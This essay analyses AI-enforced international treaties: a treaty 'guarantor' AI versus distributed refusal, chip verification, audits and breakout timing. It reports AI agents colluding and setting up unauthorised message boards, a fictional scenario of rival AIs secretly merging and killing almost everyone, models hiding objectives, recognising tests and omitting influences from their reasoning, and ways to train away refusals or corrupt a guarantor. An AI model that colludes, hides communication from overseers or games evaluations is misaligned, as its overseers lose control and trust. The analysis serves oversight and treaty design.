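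About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore good evidence about collusion among the instances of a guarantor, or within A's own AI workforce, but much weaker evidence about whether A's system would collude with B's. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed to lack enough context, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar models. They also shared a goal. A's and B's systems would be trained differently, and their principals would be rivals.

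Still, the parties should not rely on these differences. Models that protect human colleagues as readily as they protect other AIs evidently don't protect only copies of themselves. METR also mentions that agents from other companies have set up unauthorised message boards, so OpenAI's models are not the only ones that do this. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes without any intent to cooperate, which suggests they might predict each other's choices quite well. A more direct test would put models from rival developers in one environment, give them principals with opposed interests, and count how often the models jointly keep a secret from both principals.

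The fictional scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes rival AI systems colluding while they build a joint guarantor. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs secretly pursue goals their makers never intended. They propose that a single successor, Consensus-1, replace them both and enforce a peace treaty. Human experts supervise the work but rely heavily on the existing AIs to check it. Consensus-1's goals are a compromise between those of its two predecessors, and it eventually kills almost everyone.

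This is the merger that Dai described, except that the humans mistake it for a treaty between their countries. The story assumes that both AIs already have long-term goals of their own and can hide them, and it is not evidence that this is likely. But it shows why training the AIs separately is not enough if they then design the guarantor together. The parties could reduce this risk by keeping their AIs from negotiating the design in private and by having people, or much simpler tools, check the parts that matter most. Distributed refusal avoids the danger of a corrupted joint design because it has no joint system. However, A's and B's AIs could still insert a loophole useful to them into a treaty they help draft.

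### What the remedies cost

Enforcing an agreement sometimes requires AI systems to cooperate against a party that is breaking it. If B's and C's systems share information about A's hidden data centre, this could look to an outside observer much like a plot against A. Measures that make collusion harder can therefore also make enforcement harder.

If the parties train their systems separately, the systems are less likely to reason alike but may take longer to understand each other. Suppose C's system notices something odd in A's electricity use. A copy of the same model might understand the concern at once, but B's system may need an explanation or may read the data differently, while A's run continues. A day's delay matters little if the run takes six months, but it could be serious if A is about to use the finished system.

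Restricting communication can prevent the systems from combining weak evidence. Suppose five systems each have one clue that party A is cheating, and each clue is four times as likely to appear if A is cheating as if it is not. If the systems start with a suspicion of 1 per cent, one clue raises it to about 4 per cent, which is probably too low to justify an inspection. All five clues together raise it to 91 per cent, provided that they are independent. Systems that could not share their clues might each ignore the one they had. The parties could instead ban private messages but require every system to post its clues in a record that all parties can read. However, A would also read the record and learn which of its activities had exposed it.

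Closing every channel is also hard. After heavy traffic from an earlier group of agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the shared system and erased the messages on it. Agents in the next batch were exchanging messages within about a day.

Restrictions on communication between the AI systems weaken distributed refusal the least, since A's agents can refuse a forbidden order without consulting B's. But A's own agents may still need a shared record of earlier refusals, so that A cannot repeat an order until one of them complies, and any record they can write to also lets them communicate with each other.

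The parties could also reward systems for reporting invitations to conspire, and test them with fake invitations. A dedicated reporting channel would be an easy first step, since some of OpenAI's agents saw no way to alert anyone. Large rewards are riskier because a system that benefits from accusing others may report plots that don't exist. B's system may also hesitate to ask C's for help against A, in case C's system reports the request. And A could send so many fake invitations that nobody takes the reports seriously. To limit these problems, the agreement could treat any cooperation that appears in the common record as legitimate, so that systems only have to report attempts to keep something out of the record.

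Another measure would interfere less with enforcement. The parties could avoid telling each AI inspector whose work it is grading or what will happen if the grade is bad. In the experiments by Potter and colleagues, the models had both pieces of information. Withholding them would also leave the inspector without information about the other AI's earlier mistakes, but the parties could take those into account themselves after receiving the grade.

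## How much would have to be verified, and by whom?

When AI systems enforce an agreement, the parties have to verify those systems as well as one another. Suppose a system is meant to stop A from exceeding the ceiling on training. Before B relies on it, B needs answers to four questions:

- What rules did its makers train it to follow?
- Does it hold to those rules under pressure?
- Is the version that passed the tests the one now running?
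- Does A have other AI systems, or other chips, that it has not declared?

Both arrangements need an answer to the last question, because undeclared chips may be able to run without anyone's authorisation, and undeclared agents may obey an order that the declared ones refuse.

A guarantor that controls computing power has to know where the large groups of chips are. Under distributed refusal, the parties also have to know which models run on those chips, because A could keep a version of its agent from before the treaty training and give it the work that the trained version refuses.

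### Counting the inspections

Suppose each of the five parties has four models that the treaty covers and updates each of them six times a year. That makes 120 new versions a year. If every party inspects every version that the other four produce, there are 120 × 4 = 480 inspections. A shared inspectorate that checks each version once cuts this to 120. A joint guarantor with two updates a year needs ten inspections if all five parties check each update, or two if the shared inspectorate does.

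So the guarantor needs about a fiftieth as many inspections as mutual inspection would, and its advantage grows as more parties join. If A and B were the only parties, mutual inspection would take 48 inspections a year and the guarantor would need four. With ten parties, the figures would be 2,160 and 20.

The shared inspectorate saves work but loses the protection of several independent inspections. If one inspection misses a planted weakness 20 per cent of the time, four independent inspections all miss it only 0.16 per cent of the time, though the figure would be higher if the inspectors' AI tools share mistakes. The parties must also trust the inspectorate, which partly restores the joint institution that distributed refusal was supposed to avoid.

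Six updates a year also leave only about two months for each inspection. If A has to wait for B's approval before using a new version, B can hold back A's economy by inspecting slowly. Otherwise, an unapproved version may run for weeks. To save time, the inspectors could check only what has changed, but even a little extra training can remove a model's refusals.

Inspections of the guarantor would have to be far more demanding than those of a national model, since one missed fault would affect all five parties. Any of the five could have planted a fault in the guarantor, whereas inspectors of A's national model would mainly suspect A. The guarantor's inspectors would also have to check that it never punishes lawful conduct, a problem that hardly arises for a system that can only decline to help.

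If each national inspection takes ten person-weeks, 480 of them take 4,800 person-weeks. The ten guarantor inspections would take the same total if each took 480 person-weeks. That is about 18 people working for the six months between updates, which any of the parties could afford. The harder problem is that nobody knows whether any amount of work would be enough to clear a guarantor with real power.

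### What the inspectors would learn

Arms control has often failed because monitoring close enough to prove compliance also reveals military secrets. *Treaty-Following AI* claims that treaty-following agents would ease this problem because the agreements they carry out need less intrusive human inspection. This is plausible for everyday government business, where B doesn't need to watch A's ministries if it trusts A's agents.

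But B first needs a reason to trust the agents, and the ones it most wants to check may be in A's military. If B's inspectors test whether A's war-planning system would refuse an attack that the treaty forbids, they may also learn which targets it considers, what losses it accepts and which inputs confuse it. A trick that makes the system break the treaty might also work against it in a war, so an inspector who finds one has a reason to keep it secret.

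A new guarantor contains no party's war plans, so the five parties can examine it more freely. However, the inspectors would have to work in a shared building and leave the system there, so that A couldn't take a private copy to test its excuses on. Later inspections would be more sensitive, because by then the guarantor would have collected readings from every party's data centres.

A sealed computing environment could protect both sides. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one in which a chip runs only code that both parties have approved and hides each party's data from the other. A would supply the model and B the tests, and only the result would leave the environment. If B gets one pass or fail for each of A's 24 new versions a year, it learns very little about A's plans. But today's chips may not be secure enough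 to withstand an attack by a determined state.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system both sides trust could do the inspecting, which would allow checks of more complicated properties. The parties would have to build and verify that inspector together. It would in effect be a small joint guarantor whose only power is to report. Distributed refusal between military rivals may need such an inspector.

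### Finding undeclared chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They consider existing chips the weak point, because a party could hide some when it signs the agreement.

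These estimates measure computing power in H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test on satellite images, a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

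Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if one party is, the other parties cannot rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Sales and company records help, since Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The 10,000 figure for sites that are not hidden comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

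How much a hidden site matters depends on the ceiling. The proposals that they compare would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden site would reach those limits in roughly these times:

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
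| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

With a ceiling of 10²⁷, the parties can mostly ignore sites that are too small for satellites to identify, but if the ceiling is 10²⁴, a party could break the agreement in a month at a site that looks like a supermarket. The parties may also have to lower the ceiling over time, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computing, so an agreement that is easy to verify at first may become harder.

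Undeclared agents are harder to find than undeclared training runs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that breaking rules about how AI is developed takes many chips, while a few are enough to break rules about how it is used. A container of chips running an obedient old model could therefore undermine distributed refusal without showing up in overhead imagery. It could replace only a small part of A's AI workforce, but that might be enough for the essential jobs.

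Treaty-following agents could make it harder to hide a data centre, since they would refuse to help design, supply or disguise it. But this only helps if A has no undeclared agents to do that work instead.

### Watching the declared chips

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often make up for immature technology. Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot establish, and inspectors keep checking that those chips stay off.

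For chips that stay on, the parties can measure power use and network traffic to work out what kind of job is running. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers using these measurements have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. The operators in those cases were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work.

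The parties could also ask A to account for its chip-hours. A would keep a log of its training runs with regular snapshots of the model, and inspectors would choose parts of the log to rerun and check whether the results matched. A would pass if its unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden run. Suppose A declares 100,000 H100s and explains 99 per cent of a year's use. At the rate assumed above, the remaining 1 per cent is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough to break a ceiling of 10²⁵ but only about an eightieth of the amount needed to reach 10²⁷.

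Re-running work requires computers that both sides trust and a reliable record of what A's chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would provide evidence for later checks, but only about chips the parties know about.

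None of this shows whether A is running the model the inspectors tested. To check that, the parties could use *attestation*, in which a chip produces a signed statement about the software it has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is genuine, then computes a short fingerprint of the model and signs it with the key. B can compare this fingerprint with that of the version that passed, and the two will differ if even one of the model's numerical settings has changed.

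But if A extracts the key, it can sign anything. Ansari points out that researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections in Intel's processors. Attestation on AI chips also began with jobs that run on a single chip, while large models need many. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and tools as well as its model. A could run the approved model with a standing instruction that the other parties have waived the ceiling, so the fingerprint has to cover the instructions too.

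### Chips that check or enforce the rules

The most ambitious hardware proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations and sign statements about them.

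The processors in a data centre could combine their counts. A could then prove that a model took fewer operations than the ceiling allows, without revealing the exact number or how the model works. If someone opened an enclosure, it would erase its secret key and might also blow tiny fuses to destroy the AI chip. The parties could also program the processors to block certain uses, such as training above the ceiling.

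The parties would have to trust the factories as well as the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly examining a random sample of one in a thousand finished devices. If A slips 1,000 altered devices into production, this has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. The chance rises to 99 per cent for 5,000 altered devices and falls to 1 per cent for ten. Random sampling therefore protects much better against a breach of the ceiling, which takes many chips, than against an undeclared agent running on a few.

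If A and B cannot agree on one trusted design, each could make its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both and would lock if their outputs differed. C, D and E could then trust the devices without making any themselves, but only if A and B did not collude, and collusion between those two is what the smaller parties fear.

FlexHEGs could help verify how A trained a model, which version is running and how much computing it used. They could not show that an agent will refuse forbidden orders. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip can only distinguish two uses if the computations differ, so it cannot detect whether someone searching for software flaws intends to fix or exploit them. The chip could run an agreed set of tests on the agent, but the results would only be as reliable as the tests.

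Estimates of how soon this technology could be ready vary. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expected very secure versions to take several years. In April 2026 Ansari still placed them in the research stage, and rated the other main tools as follows:

| Means | What it would show or do | Maturity |
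|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a declared building | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | That a large computing load exists | Usable now, but imprecise |
| Timing signals sent to a chip | Roughly where the chip is | Near term |
| Attestation that resists a hostile state | Which model is running | Needs research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Whether a run exceeds the ceiling | Needs research |
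| Joint approval of training runs | That the required parties consented | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that operation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be in enough chips. Chips that require joint approval would come last, and they have no working prototype. The three-of-five quorum for large runs depends on them. A guarantor that issues every authorisation itself could use a simpler licence check, but this also needs research.

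### Reporting violations or preventing them

The parties could use flexHEGs only to report compliance, or also to enforce a ruleset. In a verification-only agreement, the chips can still run anything, but the other parties can see whether party A is complying. Under an enforced ruleset, the chips block forbidden runs, and only firmware signed by all or most of the parties can change the rules. An enforced ruleset works much like a shared system that withholds a key, though it may not need any AI judgement.

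An enforced ruleset seems safer, but Aarne and Petrie argue that it would probably be less stable. In their model there are two rivals, and each values keeping the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If one side breaks the agreement, a race follows with probability *c* of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability *p*. It does better by keeping the agreement as long as

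*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as *p* is below 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, *p* has to be below 56 per cent, so the agreement holds only if any head start is small.

In a verification-only agreement, B can start racing as soon as it sees A's violation, so *p* should stay fairly close to 50 per cent. Under a ruleset, A first has to get round the restrictions on its own chips. If it does, B's chips stay locked until B also gets round its own restrictions or the parties sign new firmware. A may be able to block that firmware by withholding its signature, so *p* could be much higher.

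The ruleset's advantage is that one violation doesn't instantly free everyone's chips for an unrestricted race. It would also be the better choice if a party could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before the others could respond. Aarne and Petrie consider this implausible at present.

The values in the model are guesses, and it leaves out small parties. C, with a tenth of the world's capacity, has little chance of winning a race and so little reason to start one. If the parties therefore inspected only A's and B's AI models, mutual inspections would fall from 480 to 192. But A could then pay C to do the forbidden work, so the parties would still have to watch C's large data centres.

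### What an audit can find inside a model

Hardware can show which model is running, but the parties also have to find out what that model will do. Scher and Thiergart thought that, with a few years of research, developers could probably make AI systems like those of 2024 refuse to violate international agreements. They thought others could probably use this for verification, but warned that this might be extremely difficult with more capable systems.

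Researchers have begun to practise this kind of audit by planting a fault and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system that developers use during training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do, and three found the hidden objective. Those three searched its training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used tools that break its internal activity into more readable parts. The fourth team, which could send the model messages but had no access to its internal settings or training data, did not find the objective.

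One failure is weak evidence, but A would probably offer B's inspectors only the fourth team's level of access when they examine a military model. The parties could let inspectors examine a guarantor much more fully because they would own it together.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not admit to it when asked. Some inspection tools that worked well alone did little to help an AI agent carry out a whole audit. In both studies, researchers planted the faults using known methods. A government that wanted to hide a secret loyalty in an AI would presumably practise against the same tools, and could make the loyalty appear only in response to a trigger that no tester can produce.

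A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for humans. Newer models may well be better at this. If a guarantor can tell when it is being tested, a thousand good results in simulated violations are weak evidence of how it will treat a real one.

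Inspectors may not catch such a model by reading its reasoning, because the written steps can leave out what influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints in questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025. A model that hid its reasoning on purpose could be harder to catch than these, which had no evident reason to hide anything.

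Finnveden and colleagues propose loyalty tests that would avoid some of these problems. They want testers at least as capable as the system they test, so that the testers would notice any clue that gave the test away. If the system is more capable, the gap should be small and several testers should check the system together. This would be hard for C, D and E because their best systems may be weaker than A's, so they might have to rely on B or a shared inspectorate to test A's models.

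Testers might also be able to alter the system's beliefs directly, so that it thought the situation was real. They could hold thousands of conversations with separate copies, some under stress, while other tools looked for signs of dishonesty. Today's audits use early versions of a few of these methods, but nobody can yet reliably change what a model believes about its situation or read its intentions.

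The most thorough test would examine every part of the model. Finnveden and colleagues illustrate the work involved with a figure they admit is invented: an AI about as capable as a human takes 50 days to understand 50,000 of a model's internal settings. At that rate, a model with a trillion settings would keep 20 million such AIs busy for 50 days. Finnveden and colleagues also estimate that having a human-level model analyse all of its own settings would cost between about a hundredth of and a hundred times as much as training it. If the analysis cost the same as training, a shared inspectorate would spend the equivalent of 120 training runs a year to examine all 120 national versions, compared with two a year for the guarantor.

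The parties could also design the guarantor to be easy to inspect, even if this made it slower or less capable. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices for transparency could eventually build very transparent AI. The parties can accept a loss of performance because a guarantor doesn't have to outperform a rival. A would be much less willing to accept one in a military system that might one day have to fight B's.

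## What happens when one party defects?

Inspectors can tell the other parties that A has broken the agreement, but someone still has to stop A before it gains from the violation. How hard that is depends on how A breaks the agreement, how quickly the others can respond, and whether enough of them do.

### Getting round its own AI

Under distributed refusal, A's leaders want a forbidden training run and their agents will not work on it. They have at least five ways round this:

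| Route | What A needs | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the agents | A copy of the model and a few engineers | A version that doesn't match the one inspectors approved |
| Switch to another model | A supplier that leaves out the treaty training | Contracts and new software across the government |
| Hide a system | Chips and a model that it never declared | Purchases, power use, informants |
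| Split the task into innocent parts | Someone who can divide the job and put the results together | Records that bring the separate orders together |
| Use people | Engineers who still have the skills | Recruitment and gossip |

The easiest plan probably combines several of these. A few trusted engineers could copy an agent, train away its refusals and run it on undeclared chips, and the retrained copy could then do most of the remaining work. A would need people only at the start, and would need few chips until the forbidden run. A may stop depending on its treaty-following agents once it has one capable agent that obeys it.

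A careful defector would also never give the forbidden order to its treaty-following agents. They would have nothing to refuse, so even a complete record of their refusals would show nothing unusual.

### A government that wanted fewer limits

A recent American dispute shows how a government can respond when a supplier restricts its use of an AI model, although no treaty was at stake. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*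 (2026).

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that his many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would in effect mean replacing Claude, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

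Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on them, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as theatre in an internal memo. It is therefore unclear how much freedom the department gained.

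Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and misapplied a law about sabotage. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a second law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read that law as not requiring a bad motive, so a reasonable fear that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation was enough. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

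The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in department work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse argued that the full court would probably take the case, since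 it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Whatever the full court decides, the department may buy its AI elsewhere, a right the district court said nobody disputed.

The dispute is an imperfect guide to distributed refusal. The two limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used its models, so the episode does not show whether a model's own refusals would hold. The department also asked only for lawful uses, whereas a treaty-following agent would apply limits that the government itself had accepted.

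Still, one strict supplier evidently achieves little when there are others. If A buys from four companies and three of them train their models to follow the treaty, A can give the forbidden work to the fourth. The fourth also has a financial incentive to accept it. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures against it would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars.

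Refusals trained into a model could count against its supplier too. The appeals court's majority noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and Steptoe reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave that incident little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. A government might use a similar law to exclude agents that put a treaty first, so the parties would need domestic laws that protect such agents.

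The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. A defector could move faster, since it needs a new model only for the forbidden work. But changing agents across a whole government is slow and hard to hide, and the agreement could require each party to announce such changes. The smaller parties could also make it costly to supply unrestricted models. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that middle powers might admit only AI agents that meet certain standards to their markets. C, D and E could likewise close their markets to any developer that sells A a version without the treaty training.

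### Attacking a guarantor

With a joint guarantor, A's own agents may obey every order, so A has to defeat the guarantor instead.

If the guarantor's computers are on A's territory, A can seize them. The effect depends on whether A's chips keep running when they lose contact with the guarantor. If they do, A only has to cut a cable to escape enforcement. If they stop, A can't use them until it extracts the key that signs authorisations. But the other parties' chips stop too, so A can demand concessions in return for restoring the guarantor. Running the guarantor at several sites in different countries would reduce both dangers.

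Corrupting an update is slower and harder to notice. With two updates a year, A might wait months for an opportunity, and inspectors would then examine its work. But if the inspectors miss the change, the other parties will keep trusting a guarantor that overlooks A's violations. Those parties then lose both its warnings and its power to respond.

A could also withdraw openly. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but when North Korea left in January 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day because it had served the rest of the period in 1993, before suspending its first attempt to withdraw. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A notice period helps only if the guarantor keeps its powers over A until the period ends and A cannot serve part of the notice years in advance.

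The slowest route is for A to secretly build a stronger system that can deceive the guarantor or break into it. The guarantor is at a disadvantage if the ceiling applies to it, because A's system would be above the ceiling. The parties could exempt the guarantor, but it would then be the most capable AI in the world and the most dangerous one for A to capture.

### The time available

*Breakout time* is the time from the start of a violation to an advantage that the other parties can no longer reverse. The agreement holds if

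detection time + response time < breakout time.

In an invented example, breakout takes 60 days and the other parties detect the violation after 20. A guarantor that needs 5 days to cut off A's computing power succeeds on day 25. A coalition of governments that needs 45 days to agree on sanctions and make them work is ready on day 65, five days too late. The coalition could succeed by detecting the violation a week earlier or responding a week faster, so governments that cannot speed up their political decisions can spend more on monitoring instead.

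Distributed refusal helps by lengthening breakout, and how much it does so depends mostly on how hard the refusal is to remove. If A's agents do half the work, their refusal doubles breakout to 120 days and the coalition has 55 days to spare. But if A can train the refusal away in three days, breakout rises only to 63 days and the coalition is again too late.

Detection times also vary. If the inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of noticing the violation each day, they take 20 days on average. The guarantor would learn of it by its deadline, day 54, about 94 per cent of the time, but the coalition would meet its deadline, day 14, only 51 per cent of the time. If success is worth 100 to A and failure is worth −50, an attempt is worth about 23 on average against the coalition and about −41 against the guarantor. So a coalition might not deter any violations even if it would stop half of them.

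By this measure, open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating. The other parties know about it at once, so even the slow coalition is ready by day 45, provided that A hasn't started preparing early. This is a reason to let parties leave openly, since a party that can't leave lawfully may cheat instead.

The guarantor may act too quickly, because five days may not be enough to discover that a faulty meter caused the alarm. In the example, though, it has 35 days to spare after it cuts off A's computing power. Since that step is reversible, the guarantor could take it immediately and leave the parties most of the remaining time to check the evidence before it does anything harsher.

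The 5-day figure also assumes that the guarantor still works. If A starts by disabling it, the others need at least the coalition's 45 days, and probably more if they have come to rely on the guarantor. They could prepare by practising a response without it, much as companies practise restoring data from backups.

### How many have to respond?

A quick response can still be too weak. Suppose again that strength is proportional to AI capacity, and that breakout comes when A's strength matches that of the parties opposing it. A starts with 40 against the others' 60. To catch up in 60 days, its strength must grow by about 0.7 per cent a day. At the same rate, breakout comes much sooner if some of the others stay out:

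| Parties that respond | Their capacity | Days until A matches them |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D and E | 60 | 60 |
| B and two small parties | 50 | 33 |
| B and one small party | 40 | 0 |
| C, D and E | 30 | 0 |

If one small party stays out, even the guarantor's 25 days leave only eight days to spare. If B stays out, A is stronger than the rest from the first day, so early detection cannot help them. If C defected instead, either A or B alone could outmatch it. Deterrence by the other parties therefore works best against the small parties, which are least likely to gain a decisive advantage.

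Capacity is not the only kind of strength. A small party with nuclear weapons, or with a factory on which A's chip supply depends, could matter far more than its tenth of the world's capacity suggests. If B had handed part of its capacity to a guarantor when it signed, the guarantor could also use that part in the response even if B stayed out.

### Why the others might stay out

Parties that all benefit from an agreement may still fail to defend it. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) analysed the same problem among citizens who want to restrain a ruler. In his model, the ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. If both resist an abuse, the ruler loses power. If only one resists, the abuse goes ahead and that group is also worse off for having resisted. The ruler can therefore abuse one group and reward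 the other for its support.

In the five-party example, A takes the place of the ruler. B is one group, and C, D and E together are the other. Suppose a violation costs each group it harms 3, resisting costs 1, and resistance works only if both groups join. If the violation harms both groups, each should resist only if it thinks the chance that the other will resist is more than one in three. So A can succeed even when it harms everyone else, if each group thinks the other is unlikely to resist.

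If the violation harms only the small parties, B gains nothing today by spending 1 to help them, but it might do so because it expects to need their help later. If A turned on B next, their help would save B 2, since B would spend 1 on resisting instead of losing 3. Helping now is therefore worthwhile if B thinks the chance that A will turn on it is above 50 per cent. But if A offers B 2 to stay out, B gives up 3 by helping, the 1 it spends and the 2 it turns down. B then does better to accept the offer, even if it is certain that A will turn on it.

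Weingast's remedy is a shared understanding of what counts as an abuse, which a constitution can provide, so that each group knows when the other will resist. A numerical ceiling helps create this understanding, but a dispute over the meaning of "AI income" would leave each party guessing what the others think. A guarantor that could only announce violations would also help, because B would know that C had heard the same announcement. But the announcement would not give B a reason to turn down A's offer.

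The parties also have to decide whether each of them must act even if the others don't. In 1867, after France and Prussia had come close to war over Luxembourg, the great powers declared it neutral under their "collective guarantee". Within weeks Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, told Parliament that this bound the guarantors only as a group and that Britain had no duty to act alone. The prime minister, Lord Derby, pointed out that the most likely violators, France and Prussia, were themselves guarantors. If either broke the treaty, the guarantors could not all act together, so the others would have no duty to defend Luxembourg against the threat that had prompted the guarantee. This caused understandable anger in Prussia.

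German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August 1914, and Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, repeated the doctrine of 1867 to the French ambassador that day. Two days later Britain went to war over Belgium, whose neutrality it considered itself bound to defend under a treaty of 1839. The wording of the treaties does not fully explain why Britain treated the two countries differently, because it also had strategic reasons to keep Germany away from the Belgian coast.

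An AI agreement could avoid this ambiguity by listing what each party must do by itself once the others have established a violation, such as stopping chip exports to A within ten days. Each party's own AI systems could apply the penalty automatically and refuse any order from that party's leaders to cancel it. This goes beyond distributed refusal but requires no central enforcer, and it might let a coalition respond almost as fast as a guarantor. B could still evade this duty the way A evades the ceiling, for instance by retraining its systems, but it would have to do so before A's violation came to light.

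### Who could stop a captured guarantor?

Once B has handed part of its capacity to the guarantor, B can no longer withhold that part from a response, but A may be able to capture it. Suppose again that each party gives the guarantor the same fraction of its capacity. The guarantor outmatches A by itself if that fraction is above 29 per cent. If A captures the guarantor, however, A outmatches all the other parties together once the fraction is above 17 per cent. Any guarantor strong enough to defeat A without help would therefore let A defeat everybody else if A captured it.

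A smaller guarantor might be a reasonable compromise. If each party gives a tenth, the guarantor has 10, A keeps 36, B keeps 27, and C, D and E keep 27 between them. The guarantor and the three small parties then have 37, just enough to outmatch A without B's help. If A captures the guarantor, it has 46 against the others' 54. The others can still win, but only if they all resist, so the small parties again depend on B. On this crude measure, both results hold for any fraction between about 9 and 17 per cent.

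Capacity matters less if the guarantor issues authorisations for chips, because a captured guarantor could approve all of A's runs and refuse everyone else's. The other parties could protect themselves by keeping a way to run their chips without its authorisation, but A would want one too and could use it to exceed the ceiling.

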